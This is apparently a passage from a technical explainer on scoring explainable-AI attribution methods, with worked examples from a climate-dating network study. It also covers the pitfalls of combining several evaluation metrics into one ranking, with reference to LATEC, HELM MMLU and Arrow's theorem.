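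The task comes from an earlier study by Labe and Barnes, who used LRP to find that the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia mattered most to such a network. The network gives each of 20 decades a probability, and the predicted year is the average of the decades' central years, weighted by these probabilities. With a probability of 0.7 for the 2060s and 0.3 for the 2070s, the predicted year is 0.7 × 2065 + 0.3 × 2075 = 2068.

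The first network is a multi-layer perceptron, or dense network. Each neuron in its first layer receives all 13,680 cells as one list, with no information about which cells are neighbours. The second is a small convolutional network, which slides a 6-by-6-cell window across the map. The dense network had a test accuracy of 67% and a typical error of 5.1 years, compared with 71% and 4.5 years for the convolutional network. Bommer and colleagues wanted the two to perform similarly so that a difference in explanation scores wouldn't just reflect a difference in accuracy.

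They explained only the maps that a network dated correctly, to within two years, and drew 50 of the explanations at random from the training and test data. For each method they report the mean skill and its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the 50 skills divided by √50. ROAD has ten values per method instead of 50, for the reason given earlier. They also scored samples that included wrong predictions and report that the findings stayed qualitatively the same.

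### The methods and the settings

| Family | Method | How it works here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Gradient | One gradient per map |
| Sensitivity | SmoothGrad | Averages the gradients of 150 noisy copies of the input |
| Sensitivity | NoiseGrad | Averages the gradients of 20 copies of the network with noisy weights |
| Sensitivity | FusionGrad | Combines 20 noisy inputs with 20 noisy networks |
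| Contribution | Input times gradient | Multiplies the gradient by the standardised temperature |
| Contribution | Integrated Gradients | Starts from a map of zeros |
| Contribution | DeepSHAP | Compares the input with maps of zeros |
| Contribution | LRP-z | Counts evidence for and against the decade |
| Contribution | LRP-α-β | Counts only evidence for the decade |
| Contribution | LRP-composite | Uses different rules for different layers |

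LRP-composite appears only in the results for the convolutional network, because on the dense network it reduces to LRP-z. The skill scores don't include computing time, although FusionGrad needs about 400 gradients per map and the plain gradient needs one.

The robustness metrics add independent noise to every cell, with a standard deviation of 0.1. ROAD removes between 1% and 50% of the cells in steps of 1%. For the localisation metrics, the marked region is a box in the North Atlantic from 10 to 80 degrees west and 20 to 60 degrees north. Top-K takes the 1,368 most important cells, which are 10% of the total. The faithfulness metrics draw their masking values uniformly between 0 and 1.

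### Results on the dense network

| Property | Metric | Skill scores | Which methods did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Both metrics | 0.85 to 0.93 | No clear difference |
| Faithfulness | ROAD | Positive for every method | Contribution methods |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness Correlation | Negative for sensitivity methods | Contribution methods |
| Complexity | Sparseness | At most 0.47 | Contribution methods |
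| Complexity | Complexity (entropy) | Lower than Sparseness | No clear difference reported |
| Localisation | Both metrics | Low | LRP-α-β |
| Randomisation | Model Parameter Randomisation Test | 0.58 to 0.99 | Sensitivity methods |
| Randomisation | Random Logit | 0.10 to 0.58 | Methods that add noise, especially FusionGrad |

Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z did best on faithfulness, with skill scores of up to about 0.6, followed by LRP-α-β with at most 0.42. DeepSHAP did worse on Faithfulness Correlation than the other contribution methods but still beat the sensitivity methods. The sensitivity methods did better than the contribution methods on the Model Parameter Randomisation Test.

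Bommer and colleagues don't conclude from the faithfulness result that the gradient is a defective method, because the metrics measure how much each cell contributed to the prediction. Contribution methods are designed to report this, but sensitivity methods such as the gradient are not.

The reference score is 1 on both randomisation tests, so the skill is 1 minus the average correlation. A skill of 0.99 means that the map produced after scrambling the weights had almost no correlation with the original. A skill of 0.10 on Random Logit means that the maps for two different decades had an average correlation of 0.90. Bommer and colleagues attribute the low Random Logit skills to the task, because neighbouring decades lie on one continuous warming trend and a network may use similar features to recognise both. They advise using Random Logit only for tasks with clearly separate classes.

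Adding noise was less useful than earlier studies had suggested. SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad were no more robust than the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients was no more robust than input times gradient.

The conference abstract *Evaluation of explainable AI solutions in climate science* (2023), by Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, reported that Integrated Gradients, LRP and input times gradient were more robust than the purely gradient-based methods, whichever network they explained. The journal article instead reports that the sensitivity methods are equally robust.

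### What changed on the convolutional network

To compare the networks, Bommer and colleagues kept one metric per property: the Local Lipschitz Estimate, ROAD, Sparseness, Top-K and the Model Parameter Randomisation Test. In the slides they presented in 2023, they used Faithfulness Correlation instead of ROAD and Relevance Rank Accuracy instead of Top-K.

Two results carried over. Most contribution methods were again more faithful, and sensitivity methods again responded more to scrambled weights. The other three properties depended on the network:

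- Robustness skills were lower overall and varied strongly. LRP-composite did best, and SmoothGrad and FusionGrad now improved on the plain gradient, while NoiseGrad did worse than the gradient.
- On Sparseness, contribution methods kept a slight lead, but LRP-α-β lost its place among them.
- On Top-K, no method on either network had a skill above 0.33. LRP-α-β had the highest skill on the dense network and the second lowest on the convolutional one, where FusionGrad came first.

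LRP-composite was the most robust method on the convolutional network, but it was less faithful than most other contribution methods and had the lowest localisation skill. Bommer and colleagues describe this as giving up faithfulness for simpler, more stable maps. DeepSHAP also lost faithfulness. They suggest this is because it handles correlated features poorly, and these features matter more in a network that learns from groups of neighbouring cells.

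A researcher therefore can't apply one network's ranking to another, even when both do the same task on the same data about equally well. LRP-α-β would look good at locating evidence after the first experiment and poor at it after the second.

### Choosing LRP-z

Bommer and colleagues turn their results into a selection procedure with three steps:

1. Decide which properties the task requires. Localisation may not matter, for example, if nobody can say in advance where the evidence should be.
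2. Compute the skill scores of every candidate method on those properties.
3. Choose a method by its skill scores or by its ranks.

For the dense network, the researchers required explanations to be robust to differences between climate runs, concise, faithful and sensitive to scrambling of the network's weights. They chose LRP-z, which was among the most faithful methods, along with input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. The methods differed little in robustness, though DeepSHAP was slightly worse than the other three on robustness and randomisation.

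The scores narrow the choice to three methods, not to LRP-z alone. In their conclusion, Bommer and colleagues name input times gradient and Integrated Gradients as suitable alongside LRP-z, which they describe as theoretically equivalent to input times gradient.

LRP-z is also relatively weak on randomisation, one of the four required properties. The paper accepts this weakness and recommends also running a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad, because it shows a different aspect of the network's decision. A researcher who put randomisation first could have chosen SmoothGrad from the same scores. The procedure has no rule for weighing faithfulness against randomisation, so users must judge that trade-off themselves.

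### Why the robustness skills bunch together

The calculations from here to the end of the Top-K example are not in the paper, but they use its published settings. They change how several of the results should be interpreted.

Bommer and colleagues attribute the similar robustness skills on the dense network to noisy climate data, which makes it hard to choose a good noise level for methods such as SmoothGrad. The similarity may also come partly from the redrawn random reference, whose very bad score pushes the skills close together near 1.

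The scaling of the maps can raise these skills further. Before scoring a map, Bommer and colleagues divide its positive values by the largest positive value and its negative values by the size of the largest negative one. If a few cells tower over the rest, most values end up close to zero. Suppose the values then have a root mean square of 0.1 and an average near zero. A completely unrelated map of the same kind would differ from this one by √2 × 0.1 = 0.141 per cell, compared with 0.408 for two random reference maps. This gives an Average Sensitivity skill of

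1 − 0.141/0.408 = 0.65

An explanation that changed beyond recognition would still appear considerably robust. If the reference were instead a shuffled copy of the method's own map, with a new shuffle each time, such an explanation would have a skill of about zero.

The reference can't explain everything, however, because the same kind of reference gave lower and much more varied skills on the convolutional network. The noise may also affect the two networks differently. Independent noise mostly cancels out when a neuron adds up the whole map. The average of 13,680 cells moves by 0.1/√13,680 = 0.0009, while the average of a 6 by 6 window moves by 0.1/6 = 0.017, about twenty times as much. The convolutional network also has a pooling layer that passes on only the largest of every four neighbouring values. A little noise can change which value is largest, and the network's gradient then moves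 to different cells.

This limits how well the robustness skills measure what the task requires. Bommer and colleagues wanted a method that is robust to differences between climate runs, but two runs differ in large connected patterns, such as a warm year across a whole continent. A map with independent noise in every cell doesn't resemble another run, so a skill of 0.90 is weak evidence that the explanation would stay the same from one run to the next.

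### A masking value that warms the map

The negative skill scores on Faithfulness Correlation also depend on the masking value. Bommer and colleagues attribute them to the gap between a cell's temperature and its masking value, which affects the output but doesn't appear in a gradient map. They recommend masking standardised weather data with uniform noise because such data most closely resembles noise.

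Uniform noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5 and standardised temperatures average 0, so masking a cell with this noise warms it by half a standard deviation on average. A linear model shows the effect. Its weights average zero, and its input is a map with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the weights. Masking a cell lowers the output by w(x − b), where w is the cell's weight, x is its temperature and b is its masking value.

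The gradient map equals w. Its correlation with the drop is the average of x − b divided by the root mean square of x − b, which is −0.5/√(1 + 1/3) = −0.43. The contribution map equals wx, and its correlation with the drop is 1/√(1 + 1/3) = 0.87. If the masking value were zero, the two correlations would be 0 and 1. The random reference has an expected correlation of zero, so these correlations are also skill scores.

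The result for the gradient changes with the temperature of the map:

| Temperature of every cell | Average of x − b | Gradient: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above average | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 standard deviation below average | −1.5 | −0.98 |

On a warm map, masking cools the cells, so masking those with large positive weights lowers the output most and the gradient looks very faithful. On a cold map, masking warms the same cells and raises the output, so the gradient looks as unfaithful as possible, even though it describes the model's sensitivity exactly in both cases.

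Real networks aren't linear, so these numbers won't match the reported ones exactly. But they show that the average skill can be negative even when the gradient has no fault, because the masking value is warmer than the average cell. Masking with noise centred on zero would remove the shift. Reporting the skills separately for early and late decades would show whether warm and cold maps give opposite results.

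### Why entropy and Gini disagree

Bommer and colleagues blame the low Complexity skills on the variability of climate data and therefore recommend Sparseness instead.

The table extends the earlier example of a map spread over a tenth of the cells, where the logarithm in the entropy formula caused a large gap between the two skills. Each row's map spreads its importance evenly over a share p of the 13,680 cells, so its Gini index is 1 − p and its entropy is ln(13,680p).

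| Share of cells with importance | Sparseness skill | Complexity skill | Skill using the effective number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 35% | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The highest Sparseness skill that Bommer and colleagues found on the dense network was 0.47. A map that spreads its relevance evenly over 35% of the cells and gives the rest none would have that Sparseness skill, but a Complexity skill of only 0.09. To reach 0.47 on Complexity, it would have to cover just 1% of the cells. Real maps don't spread relevance evenly, but the comparison shows that a low Complexity skill doesn't mean a map is as diffuse as noise.

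The last column shows the skill calculated from the effective number of cells, which is e raised to the power of the entropy. This number is 1,368 for the map in the third row, about 11,280 for a random map, and 1 for a perfectly concentrated map. The skill is (1,368 − 11,280)/(1 − 11,280) = 0.88, close to the Sparseness skill of 0.85. The entropy and the effective number of cells contain the same information and rank the methods in the same order on any one input. Almost all of the gap between the entropy skill and the Sparseness skill in this row comes from measuring skill on a logarithmic scale.

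Noisy data may still lower the skill scores on both metrics, since even the Sparseness scores are modest, at 0.47 or less. But the difference between the two metrics can be explained without appealing to the climate, and an average of their scores would mostly mix two different scales.

### A ceiling on Top-K

No method had a Top-K skill above 0.33 on either network. Bommer and colleagues suggest that they chose a poor size or location for the marked region. The region's size does matter, because of how it compares with k.

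The paper gives the region's borders but not its number of cells. The box measures 70 by 40 degrees, and the grid cells are 2.5 degrees wide and 1.9 degrees high, so the region has about 590 to 610 cells, depending on whether it includes those on the border. Top-K looks at the 1,368 most important cells. Even an explanation that put every cell of the region at the top of its ranking would have a raw score of only 600/1,368 = 0.44. A random map scores about 0.044, so the highest attainable skill is

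(0.439 − 0.044) / (1 − 0.044) = 0.41

A skill of 0.33 is 80% of this limit. It corresponds to a raw score of 0.36, meaning that about 490 of the region's 600 cells are among the 1,368 most important, compared with about 60 for a random map. The best explanation therefore marks most of the North Atlantic region as important, even though its skill looks low.

This ceiling doesn't explain every method's low skill, because all but the best scored below 0.33. Relevance Rank Accuracy has no such ceiling, since it sets k to the size of the region, yet Bommer and colleagues also report low skills on that metric for the dense network. Some methods may have placed much of the region in the top 10% of cells but not in the top 4%.

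The ceiling also affects how they finally interpret the LRP-z map. They conclude from it that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic, although they had suggested that the low localisation skills might mean the region was a poor choice. These two interpretations conflict less if the perfect score is 0.41 instead of 1. They would have avoided the problem by using Relevance Rank Accuracy, as they did in their earlier slides.

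### Two studies from 2026

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares explanation methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It traces discrepancies between earlier studies to inconsistent settings, such as different masking values, and holds the settings of the Quantus toolkit fixed so that any remaining differences come from the models. But a fixed setting may not be equally fair to every model. In the climate study, for example, the noise used to test robustness was the same for both networks but may have disturbed one much more than the other.

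*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) is closer to the original application but rejects much of the original framework. It explains networks that forecast El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, and replaces the five properties with four scores, each with a best value of 1. In the definitions below, e is the explanation map, scaled so that its squared values sum to 1.

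- Sensitivity is |∇f · e| / ‖∇f‖, where ∇f is the gradient. It measures how strongly the prediction responds when the input moves in the direction of the map, relative to the strongest possible response.
- Attribution keeps only the part of the input's departure from average that lies along e, and divides the change in prediction from this part by the full change. If the ratio R is above 1 or below −1, the score is 1/R, so doubling and halving the true change both score 0.5.
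- Robustness is the average overlap between e and the explanations of the 1% of training inputs closest to the one in question.
- Coherence is high when neighbouring grid cells have similar values, and −1 for a checkerboard of alternating signs.

Two of these changes address problems described above. Hui and colleagues object that independent noise creates physically impossible inputs, so they test robustness on real training inputs. They also object that sparsity ignores where the important cells are, even though physical processes usually produce smooth patterns. For example, a square block of 37 by 37 cells and the same number of cells scattered at random over the climate map both have a Sparseness skill of 0.85, but coherence is about 0.97 for the block and 0.10 for the scattered cells.

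The new scores also favour a different family of methods. Hui and colleagues illustrate this with the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the prediction is 2. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1) because each feature contributes 1 to the prediction. These contributions are correct, but raising both features by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged, so the explanation scores zero on sensitivity and attribution. The gradient gives (1, −1) and gets a perfect score on both.

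The same thing happens on the earlier four-place model, with zero as the average state. The gradient map (2, 3, 1, 4) scores 1.00 on sensitivity and 1.00 on attribution, as the gradient does on every linear model where these scores are defined. The contribution map (6, 3, 1, 0) scores 0.59 and 0.95, although it had the best possible AOPC. The results differ because AOPC measures how well a map finds the features that produced this prediction, while Hui and colleagues want a pattern that scientists could use to change the forecast.

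Their own method, which combines gradients from the whole training set, scored highest on attribution, robustness and coherence in every comparison they report, while the gradient has the highest sensitivity by definition. They designed both the method and the scores around the same four criteria, so a test on criteria chosen by someone else would be stronger evidence.

Coherence and robustness are scored without a reference explanation, and their fixed range of −1 to 1 doesn't make up for that. A map of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 has an expected coherence of about (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, because the product of two neighbouring values averages 1/4 and the square of one value averages 1/3. Two such maps also overlap by about 0.75, so a random map that changes with every input would have a robustness of 0.75. Noise centred on zero scores about 0 on both measures and is the fairer reference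 for methods that return positive and negative values. For a method that returns only positive values, such as Saliency, a coherence of 0.80 would be a skill score of only 0.20 relative to the uniform random map.

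## Combining several skill scores into one ranking

A comparison over several properties gives each explanation method a list of skill scores, but the user usually has to pick one method. Which one wins can depend entirely on the rule that combines the scores. Suppose three methods have these skills:

| Method | Robustness | Faithfulness | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
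| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The common rules disagree about them:

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean skill | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | A |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | B |
| Median rank (lower is better) | 3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Worst property | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | C |
| At least 0.35 on every property | Fails | Passes | Passes | B or C |
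| No other method beats it on everything | Passes | Passes | Passes | None |

### What each rule assumes

Under mean skill, a gain on one property offsets an equal loss on any other. A leads B by 0.55 on robustness and trails it by 0.20 on each of the other two properties, so A has the higher mean. Skill scores have no lower limit on many metrics, so one very negative score can also decide the result. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on benchmarks with several metrics, cites the same objection to averaging benchmark scores, that a few outlier tasks can dominate the mean.

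A weighted mean lets the user set how much a gain in one property offsets a loss in another. If robustness has weight w and the other two properties split the rest equally, A scores 0.30 + 0.65w and B scores 0.50 − 0.10w, so A ranks higher when w is above 0.27. A therefore ranks first under equal weights, where w is 0.33, but B ranks first if w is lowered to 0.25.

No set of weights ranks C first, because C always scores 0.45 and the better of A and B always scores at least 0.47. A user who wants a balanced method therefore can't select C by adjusting the weights, even though neither A nor B beats C on every skill score.

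Mean rank does not reflect the size of differences. C's lead of 0.05 over B on robustness and A's lead of 0.50 over C each count as one rank. The median rank leaves out even more, since B's would still be 1 if its robustness fell to −5.

Under the worst-property rule, a high score on one property cannot make up for a low score on another. The scores must still be on comparable scales, because the rule treats a faithfulness of 0.30 as worse than a robustness of 0.40.

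Using a minimum standard means assuming that nothing makes up for falling short and that exceeding the standard has no value. The result depends on where the user sets the standard. At 0.42 only C would pass, and at 0.50 no method would. The climate study's selection procedure, which starts from a list of required properties, is a loose version of this rule. With that study's references, no method can fail a standard of zero on randomisation, so zero is not as neutral as it looks.

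One rule removes a method if another is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. It assumes only that a higher skill score is better, but it removes few methods when there are many properties. If five properties ranked ten methods independently of each other, 8.1 methods would remain on average, compared with 2.9 for two properties.

### Why a common scale is not an exchange rate

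The size of one unit of skill depends on technical settings that have nothing to do with how much a user values the property.

Suppose a researcher measures robustness with the Local Lipschitz Estimate and then halves the noise added to the inputs. For reasonably smooth methods, this halves the distance from a perfect skill of 1:

| Method | Robustness before | Robustness after | Mean skill after | Worst property after |
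|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.525 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.567 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.725 | 0.542 | 0.45 |

B now wins by mean skill and by worst property, although the model, the explanations and the ranks haven't changed.

Even with a fixed noise level, we wouldn't know how much faithfulness a unit of robustness is worth. Only the user can decide that, by asking how much faithfulness they would give up to raise robustness from 0.40 to 0.95. Going from 0.40 to 0.50 may also matter a lot and going from 0.85 to 0.95 hardly at all, and a weighted mean of skills can't represent that difference.

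Researchers who don't know their readers' priorities can report the range of weights over which the same method ranks first. For example, they can report that method A ranks first if robustness has more than 27% of the weight, which is more useful than only naming the top method.

### Weak methods that change the winner

Ranks avoid the exchange-rate problem but introduce a different one. Suppose we add two weak methods, D with skills of (0.42, 0.20, 0.20) and E with (0.41, 0.20, 0.20). Nobody would choose either, because both are worse than A and C on everything, but they rank between C and B on robustness.

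| Method | Mean rank among three | Mean rank among five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| B | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| D | – | 4.00 |
| E | – | 4.33 |

B drops from third to fifth on robustness and loses the overall lead to C. As with min-max scaling, a researcher can change the winner by choosing which weak methods to include. Removing every method that another method beats on all properties would restore B's lead here, but an added method that is good at just one property would not be removed and could still change the order.

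Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests language models on 57 exam subjects and records several metrics for each. They ranked 15 models on world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and output length, then added Llama-2. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude-3-Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which had previously ranked below it. Adding one model could cause such a reversal in 44 of the 57 subjects.

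Significance tests on mean ranks have the same fault. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, show that the difference between two algorithms can be significant under such a test in one pool of competitors and not in another. They recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which use only the results of the two algorithms being compared.

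### Voting theory and its limits

Arrow's theorem, a result from 1950 about voting, shows that no rule based only on rankings avoids all such problems. In a comparison of explanation methods, the metrics are the voters and the methods are the candidates. With at least three methods and two metrics, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent ranking for every possible combination of metric rankings.
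- If every metric ranks one method above another, so does the overall ranking.
- No single metric always decides the result.
- The order of two methods depends only on how the metrics rank those two.

Mean rank violates the last condition, but majority voting on each pair of methods satisfies it. B beats A on two of the three properties and beats C on two, so B wins whether or not D and E are included. However, majority votes can form a cycle. On formal logic, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched through sets of three metrics to find them, so we can't infer from this figure how often a typical choice of metrics would produce one.

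Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to mean skill because mean skill uses the size of differences as well as their order. Adding a method leaves the other methods' skill unchanged, so A's lead over B can't depend on D. Mean skill does assume that a unit of skill is worth the same on every property. A user who accepts neither that assumption nor a ranking that depends on weak methods can report only the unbeaten methods instead of a complete ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) notes that most benchmarks for optimisation algorithms aim for one complete order despite the theorem.

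Gordienko and colleagues also look for cases where majority voting is safe. One is when the candidates can be arranged in a line so that each metric has a single peak and candidates rank lower the further they are from it on either side. The order A, C, B works because robustness peaks at A and falls towards B, while the other two properties peak at B and fall towards A. On HELM MMLU, all 57 subjects had single peaks in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. Researchers could run the same check on explanation metrics before using majority votes.

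### LATEC: seventeen methods and twenty metrics

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) combines ranks on a much larger scale. Its LATEC benchmark covers 17 explanation methods, three of which calculate importance from the attention weights of transformers. It uses 11 metrics for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity. The data are images, three-dimensional medical volumes and point clouds (sets of points in space that represent objects). Each type of data has three datasets and three networks, one of them a transformer. This gives 7,560 combinations of method, metric, dataset and network, each scored on 50 inputs.

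Klein and colleagues turn these 378,000 scores into ranks as follows:

1. Standardise the scores for each metric and dataset.
2. Take the median score over the inputs for every combination of dataset and network.
3. Average these medians for each type of data.
4. Rank the methods on each metric.
5. Report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks within each property.

The comparison uses medians and ranks because raw scores have no meaning of their own and a few extreme values can distort a mean. It also reports the standard deviation so that readers can see when a middling mean rank comes from a mix of very high and very low ranks. It doesn't merge the three properties into one ranking.

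The benchmark also has no random reference. Klein and colleagues say they compare methods with each other and don't measure how faithful any one of them is in general. The top-ranked method could therefore have a negative skill score.

Klein and colleagues' main recommendation is Expected Gradients, which works like Integrated Gradients but averages over many starting inputs. They describe it as consistently among the best for faithfulness and robustness. This fits images and volumes better than point clouds, where its mean ranks of 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness are about average for 14 methods. On images it also came last on all three complexity metrics, so a user who wants simple maps might reject it. Klein and colleagues give those metrics little weight because the metrics treat every pixel separately. The maps of Grad-CAM and the attention methods score as complex, although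 they look more localised and less noisy than most.

### How far metrics for one property disagree

The standard deviations show how little the faithfulness metrics agree. If metrics ranked n methods at random, the standard deviation of a method's ranks would be √((n² − 1)/12). The table compares this value with the average standard deviations in LATEC for volumes and point clouds.

| Data and network | Methods | Random ranks | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity |
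|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes, 3D ResNet18 | 14 | 4.0 | 3.07 | 3.47 | 0.45 |
| Volumes, 3D EfficientNet | 14 | 4.0 | 3.41 | 3.41 | 0.48 |
| Volumes, transformer | 17 | 4.9 | 3.61 | 3.42 | 0.64 |
| Point clouds, PointNet | 11 | 3.2 | 2.90 | 2.52 | 0.72 |
| Point clouds, DGCNN | 11 | 3.2 | 2.97 | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| Point clouds, transformer | 14 | 4.0 | 3.55 | 2.91 | 0.29 |

On the first two point-cloud networks, the faithfulness metrics agreed with each other barely more than random rankings would. The complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but they share the flaw of not accounting for where the important pixels are, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

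The amount of disagreement also depends on the method. Klein and colleagues tested on images whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks. The ranks of Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP and Kernel SHAP did so in a large majority of cases. The ranks of occlusion, input times gradient, ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input) did so in only about 27% of cases.

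This is partly because some metrics resemble some methods. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the drop in output. Region Perturbation, a faithfulness metric, also overwrites patches, and it ranks occlusion 3rd of 17 on images. Pixel flipping, which removes much smaller groups of pixels, ranks it 16th. Two studies that each used a different one of these metrics would reach opposite conclusions about occlusion.

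LATEC's published ranks also show that weak methods can change which method comes first. On volumes, input times gradient has the best mean rank for faithfulness (5.82), ahead of LRP attention (6.18), which uses relevance propagation to filter attention weights. LRP and Grad-CAM have the two worst mean ranks. If we remove them and re-rank the rest, LRP attention improves to 5.73 and takes first place. Input times gradient stays at 5.82 because it already ranked above LRP and Grad-CAM on all 11 metrics.

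### Counting the same measurement twice

When several metrics measure nearly the same property, averaging over metrics gives that property extra weight. In the three-method example, adding a second robustness metric with the same ranks gives A, B and C a mean rank of 2.0 each. Adding a third puts A first, with a mean rank of 1.8 against 2.0 for C and 2.2 for B, even though the added metrics provide no new information about the methods.

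LATEC contains a striking case. On volumes, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics (Faithfulness Correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and Monotonicity Correlation) put all 17 methods in exactly the same order. That order is close to the one in which the paper lists the methods, which suggests that many scores were tied and the software ranked them by position in the list. Recalculating the mean faithfulness ranks shows how much this one ordering matters:

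| Method | Counted three times, as published | Counted once | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 5.82 (1st) | 5.78 (1st) | 5.75 (3rd) |
| LRP attention | 6.18 (2nd) | 7.33 (5th) | 8.13 (9th) |
| Guided backpropagation | 6.73 (3rd) | 6.67 (4th) | 6.63 (4th) |
| Expected Gradients | 7.00 (4th) | 6.11 (3rd) | 5.50 (2nd) |
| DeepLIFT | 7.18 (5th) | 5.89 (2nd) | 5.00 (1st) |

If the shared order really is the result of ties, leaving it out is the right choice, and DeepLIFT should have come first.

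Pixel flipping and Deletion also count as two metrics, although they differ only in their settings. Their rankings of the 17 methods on volumes have a rank correlation of 0.95. Three of the six robustness metrics are versions of Relative Stability, which compares the change in an explanation with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal representation. On images, the attention methods all rank between 2nd and 5th on these three metrics, but between 9th and 13th on the Local Lipschitz Estimate and Max-Sensitivity. Klein and colleagues conclude that attention methods are more robust than the others, but for images this conclusion depends heavily on counting Relative Stability three times.

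Klein and colleagues recognise the danger and advise using metrics that work in different ways. They found that pixel flipping, Insertion and Deletion tend to rank methods alike, as do Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate. ROAD and Monotonicity Correlation, designed to fix weaknesses of these metrics, even correlated negatively with them.

The simplest remedy is to average in stages, first over metrics that work the same way, then over the groups within a property, and finally over properties. Each property then has the weight the user gave it, however many metrics it has. Averaging can't resolve a negative correlation between metrics. If two faithfulness metrics rank the methods in opposite orders, every method gets a similar mean, and the user has to decide which metric to rely on.

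### The area of a radar plot

A radar plot draws each property as an axis from a common centre and joins a method's scores into a polygon. Readers tend to judge the method by the polygon's area, which makes the plot an aggregation rule in its own right. With n evenly spaced axes and scores s₁ to sₙ, the area is

area = ½ × sin(360°/n) × (s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + … + sₙs₁)

The polygon's area depends on the products of neighbouring scores, so with four or more axes, changing their order can change the area. For example, a method might score 0.9 on two of five properties and 0.3 on the other three. Its polygon fills 31% of the plot if the two high scores are next to each other, but 23% if a low score separates them. The polygon for a method that scores 0.5 on every property fills 25% in any order, so the order of the axes determines which of the two methods ranks higher.

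The area also grows with the square of the scores, so doubling every skill quadruples the polygon's area. Negative skills can't appear on the plot unless its centre represents a value below zero, and changing that value changes the areas. A table or a row of bars for each property avoids these problems.

### Metrics that already mix two properties

Sorting metrics by property before averaging assumes that each metric measures only one property. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maess, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't always true. The paper distinguishes stability, which means that an explanation method's maps contain little noise, from sensitivity, which means that its maps differ between classes.

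To measure both, they compute a map for every class the model can predict, divide each map by its total, and use the maps as the columns of a matrix. The matrix has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. A small σ₁ limits how large a map can become relative to the output it explains, so they use 1/σ₁ as the measure of stability. If every singular value except σ₁ is zero, the maps of all classes are copies of each other, so they use the combined size of the singular values as the measure of sensitivity. Multiplying the two gives their stability-sensitivity metric:

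SSM = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

Maess and colleagues tested this on 100 images each from ImageNet and the MNIST digits. In LRP, the parameter γ strengthens positive contributions. With γ = 0.005, the maps were noisy but specific to each class. With γ = 0.3, they were clean but may not have distinguished one class from another. The researchers found the best balance at γ = 0.04. SmoothGrad has a similar trade-off, controlled by the amount of noise it adds to the input.

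Pixel flipping and entropy partly capture this trade-off. Entropy is supposed to detect noise, but it also penalises stable, insensitive maps because they spread importance over too many pixels. It can also miss noise. SmoothGrad with very little smoothing gives unstable maps that still have low entropy, because a few extremely strong pixels outweigh the noise elsewhere.

The three metrics also prefer different settings:

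| Data and parameter | Best by SSM | Best by pixel flipping | Best by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, γ of LRP | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, noise in SmoothGrad | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| MNIST, γ of LRP | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Maess and colleagues write that pixel flipping and entropy scores are best at intermediate values of γ. On ImageNet, however, both are best at γ = 0.30, the value the paper uses to illustrate maps with low sensitivity. A researcher who tuned LRP with either metric alone, or with their average, would get clean maps that contain little information about the particular class.

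Majority voting may work well for choosing the value of a single parameter, because the values have a natural order. If each metric's score gets steadily worse on both sides of its best γ, the majority choice is the median of the metrics' best values, which is 0.07 on MNIST.

The SSM is also an aggregation rule. It multiplies its two parts, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. Like any other metric, it has to be compared with a reference. Its lowest value is 1, which it takes when every class has the same map. If each of h classes had its own map of uniform random numbers, the SSM would be about √(4h/(3h + 1)), which is 1.14 for the ten digits of MNIST and 1.15 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On ImageNet, the three methods that Maess and colleagues tested scored between 1.24 and 1.31 at their best settings. On MNIST, LRP and Shapley values scored 1.18, Integrated Gradients scored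 1.14, which is no better than random maps would score, and SmoothGrad scored 1.00, which is worse.

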